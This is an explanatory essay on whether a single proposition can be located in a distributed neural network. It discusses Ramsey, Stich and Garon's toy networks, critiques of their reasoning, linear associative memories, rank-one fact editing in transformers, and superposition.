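# Can a single proposition be located in a distributed neural network, and does the mapping carry over to other networks?

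## What it would mean to locate a proposition in a network

An artificial neural network is a system of many simple computing elements, joined by connections of adjustable strength, that learns an ability from examples. A trained network can give correct answers about many facts, although nobody has entered those facts as sentences or table rows. The same connection strengths produce all the answers. Philosophers of mind asked whether anyone could say how the connection strengths in a very small network store a single proposition, such as that dogs have fur. AI researchers now ask much the same question about large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

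Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in networks of a certain kind no identifiable part stands for any one proposition. They supported this with two small networks, one trained on sixteen propositions and the other on seventeen. They concluded that if human memory works in the same way, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, rejected that conclusion. His restatement of their argument also distinguishes matching one belief to one state of one network from finding a rule that holds across networks. Much of the later evidence bears on this distinction.

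### Units, weights and training

The elements of a network are its units. Each unit carries a number, its activation, and every connection between two units has a weight, which may be positive or negative. The influence of one unit on another, as Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, defines it, is the activation of the sending unit times the weight of the connection. The receiving unit adds up all the influences that reach it, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and turns the total into its own activation by some fixed function $f$:

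$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of sending unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$. Suppose two units with activations 1 and 0.5 connect to a third with weights 2 and −2, and the third has a bias of −0.5. The total is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The logistic function, a common choice of $f$, maps any total to a value between 0 and 1, and here it gives an activation of about 0.62.

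Input units receive a numerical code for the question, and output units give the answer. One or more layers of hidden units lie between them and stand for neither the question nor the answer.

Training sets the weights and biases, and nobody chooses what the hidden units respond to. In backpropagation, the most widely used method, the weights start at random values. The trainer presents an example and compares the network's output with the correct one. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, calculating how a small change in each weight and bias would affect the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, training typically takes hundreds of thousands of such rounds. Any one example can therefore change weights throughout the network, and the next example will shift many of the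 same weights again.

After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations change with every input. This leads to the usual view, which Smolensky reports, that the weights encode what the system knows.

### Local and distributed encoding

The simplest way to store several items in a network is to give each its own part of the network. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. For example, a toy network might classify two propositions, "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), with a positive output meaning "true" and a negative one "false". In a local version, one hidden unit is active only for the dog proposition and has a weight of 1 to the output, while another is active only for the fish proposition and has a weight of −1. Cutting the second unit's connection to the output removes the verdict on fish without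 changing the verdict on dogs.

A distributed version has no units reserved for a single proposition. The same two units are active for both propositions, but in different proportions. Their activations might be 2 and 1 for the proposition about dogs, and 1 and 2 for the one about fish. Output weights of 1 and −1 then give the correct verdict on each proposition, and both verdicts depend on both weights.

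| Weights to the output | "Dogs have fur" (2, 1) | "Fish have legs" (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 (true) | −1 (false) |
| 1 and 0 | 2 (true) | 1 (true) |
| ⅓ and ⅓ | 1 (true) | 1 (true) |

Changing only the second weight, as in the middle row, reverses the answer for fish but also changes the output for dogs. Reversing the answer for fish while keeping the output for dogs at exactly 1 requires changing both weights together, as in the last row.

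Real networks store many patterns in the same thousands or billions of weights. Hinton and colleagues observe that, because each connection strength helps to store many patterns, nobody can point to the place that holds a particular item. They consider this sharing an advantage. If training changes the weights so that a network links chimpanzees with liking onions, the output for gorillas shifts too, because gorillas have a similar activation pattern. A local scheme needs extra machinery to generalise in this way. They add that different kinds of content may have separate modules, with distributed patterns inside each, so that a representation can be "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Finding the region of a network that deals with animals would therefore not be enough to locate the fact about dogs.

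Ramsey and colleagues reserve the phrase "widely distributed" for networks in which it is impossible to isolate the representation of a particular proposition among the units, weights and biases. This is a stronger condition than propositions sharing weights. The last row of the table is a reason not to assume that sharing makes isolation impossible, because one verdict changed without the other even though the weights there serve both propositions.

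### Propositions and beliefs

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, something that can be true or false. "Dogs have fur" and its French translation express the same proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sets out a standard view on which propositions have concepts as their parts. But finding the concepts is not enough to find the proposition, because units that respond to dogs and units that respond to fur would be equally active in a network that stored the proposition that dogs have no fur.

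To believe a proposition is to take it as true. Whether a neural network can have beliefs in the full sense is controversial, but we can ask where a proposition is located without settling that. Ramsey and colleagues credit their networks with stored information because, given the code for one of the training propositions, the network returns the correct verdict. This test may be too generous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes stored beliefs from tacit ones, such as the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, which most people have never considered and would work out on the spot. A network might also derive a correct answer from other stored material. Hinton and colleagues go further and hold that distributed memories have no sharp line between recall and plausible reconstruction.

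People also hold beliefs that they are not using. Ramsey and colleagues remark that most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but have probably not thought of it today until now. This is a standing belief, and it becomes active while someone is drawing on it. A person has an enormous number of standing beliefs at once, but a network has at most one overall pattern of activation at a time, and its activations last only while it processes an input. Standing beliefs would therefore have to be in the weights and biases, while active beliefs would show up in the activations. Chalmers divides the two in the same way.

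Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for the common-sense thesis that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. The dispute is mostly about discreteness, which has two distinct aspects.

The thesis holds that a person can gain or lose a single belief without changing the others. It seems possible, for example, that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The thesis allows that he could not have had this belief without others about cars, keys and refrigerators. It requires only that he can gain or lose it once he has those.

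The other side concerns how beliefs and desires are used. Alice wanted to go to her office both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she went. According to common sense, there is a fact about which desire moved her. Her desire to send e-mail may have played no part, even though it would have made her go if the assistant had been away. Common sense treats beliefs the same way, as states that may have an effect on one occasion but not on the next.

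Some philosophers would see no need to search for a proposition in a network. On the view that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls superficialism, a belief is a pattern of dispositions, rather like a personality trait. No single inner state has to correspond to a belief, just as no single inner state makes a person extraverted. A superficialist can therefore accept that the weights contain no separable record of $p$ and still say that the network believes $p$. The search matters to those who think that beliefs are inner representations with causal powers of their own.

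### Projectible predicates

We also make common-sense generalisations about beliefs based on their content. For example, people who believe that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and who come to believe that there is snow in the mountains, typically come to believe that the train will be late. Such a generalisation applies even to people we have not yet observed, and only some predicates can support one.

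The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with an example about emeralds. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations give us reason to expect that emeralds dug up after the date will be green, but no reason to expect that they will be grue, and therefore blue. A predicate is projectible if it supports such inferences from observed cases to new ones, as "green" does and "grue" does not.

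Ramsey and colleagues say that "believes that dogs have fur" is a projectible predicate in common-sense psychology. Their challenge is to find a predicate that is also projectible, is stated in terms of units, weights and activations, and applies to the networks that store this proposition. A list of each such network and its weights would apply to them all, but it would not help predict whether a new network stores the proposition.

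### Three questions about location

To ask where a network stores $p$ is to ask at least three things, and they can have different answers.

The storage question is which part of a particular network stores $p$. That part could be a combination of ten thousand weights, each contributing a share, rather than a single place. In the distributed toy network, it consists of both of the network's two weights.

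The separation question is whether that part can act, or be absent, without the others. This is possible even when storage is scattered. A word processor may keep pieces of one sentence at many addresses in a computer's memory, and someone who knows the addresses can still erase only that sentence. But being able to remove a proposition separately does not show that the network uses it separately. In the toy network, one can reverse the verdict on fish alone, yet both weights contribute to every verdict, including the one on dogs. The arithmetic gives no way to identify a share of either weight that belongs to the fish and is idle during the verdict on dogs.

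A description of where one network stores $p$ may not apply to another. A second toy network gives the same two verdicts with output weights of 3 and −2, so "weights of 1 and −1" describes only the first network. More generally, any network that uses the same activation patterns will classify "Dogs have fur" as true if twice its first output weight plus its second is greater than zero. But this condition is little more than a restatement of the fact that the output is positive, and it fails for a network that codes dogs and fur by a different pattern. Unit labels don't carry over either, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes what "hidden unit 3" refers to without changing the network's behavior. A useful description has to be abstract enough to survive such differences and still explain something about how the network produces its answer. One proposal,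 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is to describe how activation patterns cluster, since networks of different designs may have similar clusters.

Corbí addresses the contrast between storage and carry-over. Philosophers distinguish a token, a particular instance, from a type, the kind to which it belongs. Henry's belief about the keys is a token, and if his wife has the same belief, hers is another token of the same type. In setting out the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, Corbí allows that a researcher might work out exactly how one network encodes that dogs have fur, but writes that this would establish at most a "token-token correlation", a match between one particular belief and one particular state of one network. By the argument's standard, the researcher would need a systematic mapping, a rule that takes kinds of belief to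 kinds of network state.

Corbí's example of a systematic correlation is between being a liquid and having certain molecular properties. Water and mercury are very different substances, but in both the molecules or atoms stay close together while sliding past one another, and anyone who knows this can say something about a liquid not yet tested. A token-token correlation doesn't support such predictions, so even if it answers the storage question for one network, a researcher has to start again with the next. Corbí adds that mappings can be approximate, especially between everyday and scientific descriptions, so whether a mapping carries over may be a matter of degree.

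### The parts of a transformer

Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models. Nearly all of these are transformers, a design from 2017 that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the dominant architecture of current assistants. Such a model takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Each token in the text first becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, which the model looks up in a large matrix with one entry for every token in its vocabulary. The embedding is the starting state of what researchers call the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position in the text. The layers of the model then add to it in turn. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position as a plain sum:

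$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

The term $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what that layer's two components contribute.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head scores the current and earlier positions and uses the scores to compute a weighted sum of information from them. In "The capital of France is", attention can bring information about "France" to the last position, where the model has to produce the next word. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. As *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the MLP projects the residual stream into a space with more dimensions, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back down. It is in effect a small network with one hidden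 layer, the same general kind that philosophers discussed in 1990. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can calculate how much each component put into the stream as the model produced "Paris". But these contributions are activations, and a large one from an MLP does not show which of its weights hold the fact, or what else those weights hold. The weights are in the embedding matrix, the attention and MLP components and the final matrix, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. If a user types that the car keys are in the refrigerator, the model can answer a question about the keys from its activations alone. But "Paris" has to come from the weights if the prompt does not name the capital of France.

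## Two small networks trained on sixteen and seventeen propositions

Ramsey and colleagues built two networks to illustrate distributed storage of propositions. Each has fewer than a hundred adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a large language model, so a reader can check some of the researchers' inferences by hand.

### Network A

Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Each input unit connects to every hidden unit, which gives 64 weights, and each hidden unit connects to the output unit, which gives 4 more. The hidden and output units also have one bias each, so training sets 73 numbers in total.

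A proposition enters the network as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, one for each input unit. The first eight digits stand for the animal and the last eight for the property. The verb is always "have", so it needs no code. The training set contained ten true propositions and six false ones, all about dogs, cats and fish. The table gives six of these sixteen propositions, the one that Ramsey and colleagues added for Network B, and one that they taught to neither network.

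| Proposition | Animal code | Property code | Correct output | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) | A and B |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) | A and B |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | 1 (true) | A and B |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | 0 (false) | A and B |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | 0 (false) | A and B |
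| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | 1 (true) | A and B |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) | B only |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | 1 (true) | neither |

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation until it consistently output more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one. When the trained network receives the code for "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently in hundredths), and the output unit combines these into a value that stands for "true".

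The same hidden units, output weights and biases serve the other fifteen propositions. The input weights overlap almost as much. The four 1s in the code for fur switch on input units 13 to 16, and each of those units also belongs to the codes for several other properties. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part of Network A represents any one proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in one of the network's answers.

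### The semantic network and Network B

For contrast, they used an older kind of model, a semantic network in the style of the psychologists Collins and Quillian. Unlike Network A, it is a diagram of labelled nodes and links that a researcher draws by hand. Each proposition has its own node, and labelled links join that node to the concepts involved.

To delete one proposition from such a model, the researcher erases its node and links and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. The model also gives a clear sense to the idea that a proposition took part in an answer. A question sets off activation that spreads along the links, and the search may end before it reaches, say, the node for "Cats have paws". In that case the proposition was in memory but had no part in the answer.

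Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would show up as one extra node. They found that the differences between Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and they could not systematically match these differences with separate beliefs. They took this as vivid support for their conclusion about Network A. If no identifiable part of B corresponds to the added proposition, it seems that networks of this kind have no parts that correspond to single propositions.

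### What caused the differences

This inference holds only if the seventeenth proposition made the two networks different. Ramsey and colleagues report that they trained B in the same way as A, apart from the added proposition, but they do not say whether both networks started from the same weights. If they followed the usual practice, which Berkeley describes in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, and drew fresh random weights for B, the networks already differed throughout before training.

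In that case, two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would probably also have shown many widespread differences, and nobody would have read those as evidence of an extra belief. Any set of weights that puts every output above 0.9 or below 0.1, as required, meets the training criterion, so many different sets will pass. Network B answers all sixteen of A's propositions correctly, so its weights also solve A's task. A and B are therefore two of the many solutions to the sixteen-proposition task, and B also gives the correct answer to the proposition about fish and eggs.

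A better experiment would train several networks on the sixteen propositions from different random starting weights, to measure how much networks vary when they learn the same thing. It would also train a network on all seventeen propositions from A's starting weights, with the examples in the same order. The comparison would still be rough, because the larger set might take longer to learn, and every weight that the propositions share would keep changing during the extra training.

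The missing control does less to weaken their other claim, that networks storing "Dogs have fur" form a "chaotically disjunctive set". If random starts alone produce very different networks, a description that fits all of them is harder to find, so that claim still holds. But the differences between A and B are poor evidence that a single proposition has no separable encoding within one network.

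### Adding the seventeenth proposition by hand

In the published input codes, "Fish have eggs" is the only one of the seventeen propositions with a 1 in the ninth or tenth place. For the other sixteen, input units 9 and 10 have an activation of 0, so changing the weights from these units would not affect the network's verdicts on them.

It follows that one can add the new proposition to the trained Network A by changing only the four weights that lead from input unit 9. A convenient way is to make the code for "Fish have eggs" produce the same hidden activations as "Fish have scales", which Network A already classifies as true. The two codes have the same digits for fish. After that, scales switches on units 11 and 12, while eggs switches on units 9, 10 and 13. Hidden unit $j$ receives the same total in both cases if

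$$w_{9j} = w_{11,j} + w_{12,j} - w_{10,j} - w_{13,j}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input unit $i$ to hidden unit $j$. Once all four weights from unit 9 have these values, the output for "Fish have eggs" equals the output for "Fish have scales", which is above 0.9. The other 69 numbers stay as they were, and so do the outputs for the original sixteen propositions, to the last decimal place. Putting the four old values back removes the addition.

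Four subtractions are enough to store the seventeenth proposition, so storing it does not require widespread changes. The widespread changes came from training a whole network again, from a new random start, or from both. The small change needed here also bears on a complaint that Ramsey and colleagues report from their critics, that people can learn a single fact by being told it, whereas a network like the one Ramsey and colleagues trained would need massive retraining.

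The differences between A and B should relate systematically to the added proposition in one place, the eight weights from input units 9 and 10. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the sending unit, so these weights would have stayed at their starting values throughout A's training, and in B only the example about fish and eggs could have changed them.

But this result depends on the coding, which happens to give "Fish have eggs" two input units of its own and gives none to any of the original sixteen propositions. Ramsey and colleagues could fairly reply that this proposition is partly local and that their claim was about fully distributed ones. The four weights also don't contain the proposition on their own, because they produce the right verdict only in combination with the rest of Network A. The formula would give different values in a network with different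 weights.

### Sixteen items or one rule

It is also unclear how many propositions Network A stores. Three animals and seven properties make 21 combinations, and the training set included sixteen of them. Ramsey and colleagues tested the network on two of the other five, and it correctly output that cats have legs and that cats do not have scales. They mention this in reply to critics who doubted that such networks could generalise.

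However, it raises a difficulty for their description. They count a proposition as stored if the network gives the correct verdict on it, and by that test the network also stores the proposition that cats have legs. One could say that it stores sixteen propositions and derives the others, but one can't tell from the verdicts which propositions it was taught. With a semantic network, one could settle the question by counting the nodes.

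A regularity in the codes makes the difficulty worse. The property codes for scales, fins and gills each contain two 1s, those for fur, paws and legs contain four, and the code for fleas contains six. Among the sixteen training propositions, those about dogs or cats are true if the property code has at least four 1s, and those about fish are true if it has fewer. The same rule gives the right answers for "Cats have legs", "Cats have scales" and "Fish have eggs", whose property code has three 1s. Ramsey and colleagues do not mention the regularity, and they do not report how Network A responded to "Fish have eggs" before they trained Network B on it.

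A network with no hidden units could not learn this rule. Changing "scales" to "legs" switches on input units 13 and 14, which has to make a false proposition true for dogs and a true one false for fish. If the input units fed straight into the output unit, switching on those two units would push its total input in the same direction for both animals. The hidden units therefore have to recode the input. Berkeley describes hidden units as detectors of whatever input properties the task requires, and reports that one network trained to judge the validity of arguments had developed rules close to those of natural deduction. The hidden units of Network A may likewise respond to something like the number of 1s in the property code, together with whether the animal is a fish. Checking this would require analyzing the weights, because the network's outputs would be the same whether or not the hidden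 units worked this way.

If Network A works that way, a search for its record of "Dogs have fur" would fail, but distributed storage would have little to do with the failure. The network would hold a rule from which the proposition follows, with no separate record of the proposition. A conventional computer program could apply the same rule in a line or two, and it would have no separate part for dogs and fur either. Network A would then differ from the semantic network mainly in using a rule instead of a list of propositions.

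Philosophers who do posit a list of stored sentences have trouble saying what is on it. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that a person has too many standing beliefs for each to have its own stored sentence. Defenders of stored sentences therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores explicitly, from derivative ones, which it is only disposed to produce. In Egan's view, they have not explained how the two are related. Ladbury (2000), in *The Idea of a Cognitive Science*, recounts a suggestion by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a mind might have a core library of sentences and a separate mechanism for deducing others from it. Dennett also saw a problem. The mechanism needs information about which sentences to retrieve, and if it keeps that information in a library of its own, it needs another mechanism to consult that library. Still, on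 such a theory it would make sense to ask whether a given sentence was in the library. In Network A, however, the weights that produce the trained answers also produce the untrained ones, and there is no obvious line between a library and a mechanism.

Deleting one proposition may also affect others. Egan notes that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. The second belief follows from the first. If Network A relies on a rule, "Dogs have legs" and "Cats have legs" may be linked in a similar way, and a change that reversed only one of them would have to add an exception to the rule.

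### The activation pattern as the belief

Several people suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that the separate beliefs were points in the space of activations. The four activation values that Network A produces for "Dogs have fur" define a point in a four-dimensional space, and every proposition has its own point.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that activation patterns don't last, whereas people keep many beliefs they are not using, such as beliefs about kangaroos. This is a good reply for standing beliefs, but it is weaker against the more modest proposal that only active beliefs are activation patterns. Egan sees no reason to explain both kinds of belief in the same way. She suggests explaining standing beliefs by the connection strengths and the network's learning history, and active beliefs by the current pattern in the hidden units.

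Even the modest version has a problem, because having a point in the four-dimensional space cannot be what makes the network treat a proposition as true. "Fish have legs" also has a point there, and Network A classifies it as false. An untrained network with random weights would produce some point for "Dogs have fur" as well. The classification depends on the output unit, whose four weights and bias define the same flat boundary for every proposition, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. A researcher can tell from the pattern which proposition the network is processing, but the network's acceptance of it also involves weights that all the propositions share.

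Other critics proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, which raises the question of whether one disposition can act without the others.

### A hidden code

Critics also object that networks like A and B may store propositions separately in a way nobody has yet noticed. They compared the networks to a word processor, which scatters sentences across memory so that they look inseparable to anyone who inspects the memory addresses without knowing the system.

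Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out a hidden code of this kind, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their case. But they say their critics have to show that such a code is likely and not just possible.

This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition played a causal role in Network A's computation. If a discovery about the weights could answer the question, the question makes sense and they did not know the answer. They had shown only that no separate encoding is visible when the weights and biases are examined individually, which would not reveal a code spread over combinations of weights.

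According to Ladbury, Smolensky later proposed treating all of a network's weights together as the coordinates of a single point in an abstract space. Some region of that space contains all the settings that give correct answers on the sixteen propositions. The settings that are also correct on the seventeenth form a smaller region inside it. If a disturbance moved Network B's point out of the smaller region but not out of the larger one, B would have lost the seventeenth proposition and kept the other sixteen. Restoring the four old weights from input unit 9 in the hand-altered version of Network A could move its point in the same way, provided that the original A did not already accept "Fish have eggs".

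Smolensky's proposal makes clear what it means for a network to lose one belief at a time. But its regions are sets of possible weight settings, not groups of units or connections, so it does not locate a belief in any part of the network. Smolensky accepted this, and also that beliefs defined this way have no separate causal role in the network's processing. The proposal therefore meets only part of what the critics needed.

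### Forster and Saidel's counterexample

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) responded to Ramsey and colleagues with a counterexample network. They take the argument of Ramsey and colleagues to rest on the principle that if the units and connections encoding one item are active, every other item encoded by the same units and connections must be active too. Egan describes their network as a very simple distributed one in which a single representation can be added or deleted, even though it is spread across the network. Egan concludes that an item can be functionally discrete without having its own separate part of the network.

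One such network is enough to refute a general claim that distributed storage rules out discrete items. It does much less to meet the burden that Ramsey and colleagues set when they conceded that a hidden code was possible. A single network in which one item can be added or removed separately does not make it likely that backpropagation produced the same arrangement in Network A, or that it would do so in a network with thousands of items.

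The counterexample must also meet another condition: the features that make the item separable must be the same ones that are distributed. A network might spread its items over shared weights but also have one connection that serves a single item. If someone adds or deletes that item by changing that connection, the item is separable only through a part of the network that is not distributed. The four-weight change to Network A fails this condition because it works through an input unit that no other proposition uses.

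A harder test would be to reverse Network A's output for "Dogs have fur" without changing its outputs for the other fifteen propositions. Every input unit that is active for this proposition is also active for others, so the change would have to alter weights that other propositions also use. The toy network with output weights of ⅓ and ⅓ passed a similar test, but it had only two propositions. With more propositions, the result depends on how many weights are free to change and how much the activation patterns overlap.

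## The mathematics of storing many items in the same weights

A linear memory makes it easy to see when one stored item can change without changing the others. It is a network with one output and no hidden units or biases. Its output for an input $k$ is $w\cdot k$, which multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the results.

### A memory with two weights

In a small example, three items have the inputs (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the correct answer to each is 1, for "true". A memory stores item 1 if its first weight is 1, whatever the second weight $w_2$ is, because item 1 multiplies $w_2$ by 0. Storing item 2 as well requires $0.6 + 0.8w_2 = 1$, which gives $w_2 = 0.5$, so the weights (1, 0.5) store both items.

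To erase item 1 alone, we have to subtract a part of these weights that changes the answer to item 1 from 1 to 0 and leaves the answer to item 2 at 1. That part must give 1 on the input (1, 0) and 0 on the input (0.6, 0.8), and only (1, −0.75) does both. If item 1 is stored with item 3 instead of item 2, the same calculation gives a different part. If item 1 is stored by itself, the smallest weights that hold it are (1, 0), and we can subtract all of them.

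| Items stored | Weights | Part to subtract to erase item 1 | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0.33) | (1, −1.33) | (0, 1.67) |

Item 1 is separable in each of these memories, even though both weights help store both items in the last two. But its separable part depends on which item is stored with it. Subtracting (1, −0.75), item 1's part in the second memory, from the third memory would erase item 1 but also lower the answer to item 3 from 1 to 0.65.

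The part to subtract depends only on the companion item's input, not on its correct answer. If the correct answer to item 2 were −1, for "false", the weights would be (1, −2) instead of (1, 0.5), but the part to subtract would still be (1, −0.75).

All three memories satisfy $w\cdot(1, 0) = 1$, as does every other memory that stores item 1, whatever else it holds. On a graph of all possible pairs of weights, the pairs that meet this condition form a straight line, the simplest case of the regions in weight space that Smolensky proposed.

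The condition for item 1 involves only the first weight because of the particular input that codes the item. The matching condition for item 2, $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2 = 1$, involves both weights. Setting the first weight to 0 would not erase item 1 cleanly, because in the memory with items 1 and 2 it would also cut the answer to item 2 from 1 to 0.4. So all the memories that store an item can satisfy the same condition on the whole set of weights even when they have no removable part in common. This condition depends on every memory coding the item by the same input, so whether it is projectible is a further question.

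### More items than dimensions

Storing items 1 and 2 fixes both weights, and therefore the answer to item 3, which is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. The input for item 3 equals 0.35 times the input for item 1 plus 0.75 times the input for item 2, and a linear memory combines the answers in the same proportions.

Two weights cannot store all three items if the answers must be exactly 1. The weights with the smallest total squared error are about (0.98, 0.46), and they give answers of 0.98, 0.96 and 1.06. Item 1 can also no longer be erased exactly, because the weights subtracted would have to give 0 on the other two inputs. Those inputs point in different directions, so only (0, 0) gives 0 on both.

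The result is different under a looser standard, where any answer above 0.5 counts as "true". Item 1 can then be lost on its own, because the weights (0, 1.25) give answers of 0, 1 and 0.75 to items 1, 2 and 3. But item 3 can't be lost on its own, because whenever the answers to items 1 and 2 are both above 0.5, the answer to item 3 is above 0.55. By this standard the memory also accepts item 3 before being taught it, much as Network A accepted "Cats have legs".

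Network A has the same shortage of dimensions at its input. Each of its sixteen training codes joins one of three animal patterns to one of seven property patterns, so at most nine of the codes are linearly independent. Its hidden units make the problem less severe. For small changes, a network with hidden units behaves like a linear memory in which each item's input is a list of sensitivities, one for each of the network's adjustable numbers. Each sensitivity measures how much the item's output changes when that number changes slightly. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers, so each list has 73 entries. If the list for "Dogs have fur" is not a weighted sum of the other fifteen lists, some small change to the network moves that output and, to a first approximation, leaves the others unchanged.

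The sixteen lists are more than long enough to be independent, but only a calculation from the trained weights could confirm that they are. Reversing the verdict would take many such steps, and the lists change a little after each one. Still, the arithmetic gives no reason to think that sharing weights prevents that reversal.

### The rank-one update

In larger networks each answer is a list of numbers, and the weights form a matrix $W$. Researchers call the input pattern a key, $k_i$, and its answer a value, $v_i$. The memory should satisfy $Wk_i = v_i$ for every stored pair. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) treated a layer of an image generator as such a memory to change the rules it draws by, for example so that trees grow out of church towers.

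The simplest recipe gives each item a term of its own and adds up the terms:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

The term $v_i k_i^\top$, called an outer product, is a table that multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key. If all keys have length 1, presenting key $k_j$ to this memory returns

$$Wk_j = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

The second part is interference from the other items, each weighted by the overlap $k_i\cdot k_j$ between its key and the one presented. If the keys are orthogonal (every overlap is 0), the interference vanishes and we can erase an item by subtracting its term. In the two-weight example, items 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.6, so adding their terms gives the weights (1.6, 0.8) and an answer of 1.6 to both questions instead of 1.

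Hinton and colleagues note that using orthogonal patterns removes interference but also removes the overlaps that let a network generalise, for example from chimpanzees to gorillas. They use the term "interference" only when the items are unrelated and the overlap is therefore harmful.

With overlapping keys, the usual choice is the matrix that minimises the total squared error, as in the three-item example. To give key $k_*$ a new value $v_*$, we add a change $\Delta$ to the existing matrix $W_0$. The change must correct the answer to $k_*$, so

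$$\Delta k_* = v_* - W_0k_*$$

It should also disturb the other answers as little as possible. The total disturbance is

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta k_i\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top), \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$$

Here tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Minimising this sum under the constraint, with a list of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ and using the constraint to find $\Lambda$ yields

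$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Mathematicians call this a rank-one update because every row of the change is a multiple of the same list, $C^{-1}k_*$. Bau and colleagues derived it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) later applied it to a layer of a language model, estimating $C$ from Wikipedia text.

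The other items enter through $C$. Without it, the change would run along $k_*$ itself and spill over onto every key that overlaps with $k_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ turns the change away from the directions that the other keys occupy. For the memory that holds items 1 and 2,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

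This is the removable part from the table. With item 3 as the companion, the formula gives (1, −1.33). With all three items in the memory, exact erasure is impossible, but the formula still finds the least harmful change. That change leaves the weights at (0, 1.4) and the answers at 0, 1.12 and 0.84.

Bau and colleagues point out that the direction of the update depends on the keys, not on the stored values. So the part of the weights that belongs to one fact depends on which other questions the network can answer, not on its answers. An editor does not need a list of those questions, because $C$ is a single sum over all the keys. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends the calculation to a batch of new items at once.

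Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out how a trained matrix memory changes when one pair is left out of training. In their set-up each item's value is also a possible wrong answer for every other key, so removing one pair alters the training problem for all the rest. The main effect on the weights is still a single outer product, the one for the missing pair, transformed by the inverse of the Hessian for the remaining items. The Hessian measures how sharply the training error curves as the weights move in each direction. For squared error it is $C$, up to a constant factor.

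These two memories differ only in the extra item, so they allow a comparison that Networks A and B could not provide. The result applies to random keys and values in the limit of very large memories, and to a training problem without the many alternative solutions that hidden units create.

### Superposition

A $d \times d$ matrix can hold at most $d$ items if their keys must be orthogonal, because a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ orthogonal directions. It can hold many more if the keys can overlap slightly. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have an overlap of only about 0.03. Researchers use the term "superposition" when a network adds together more items than it has dimensions, with overlaps small enough that the items remain distinguishable.

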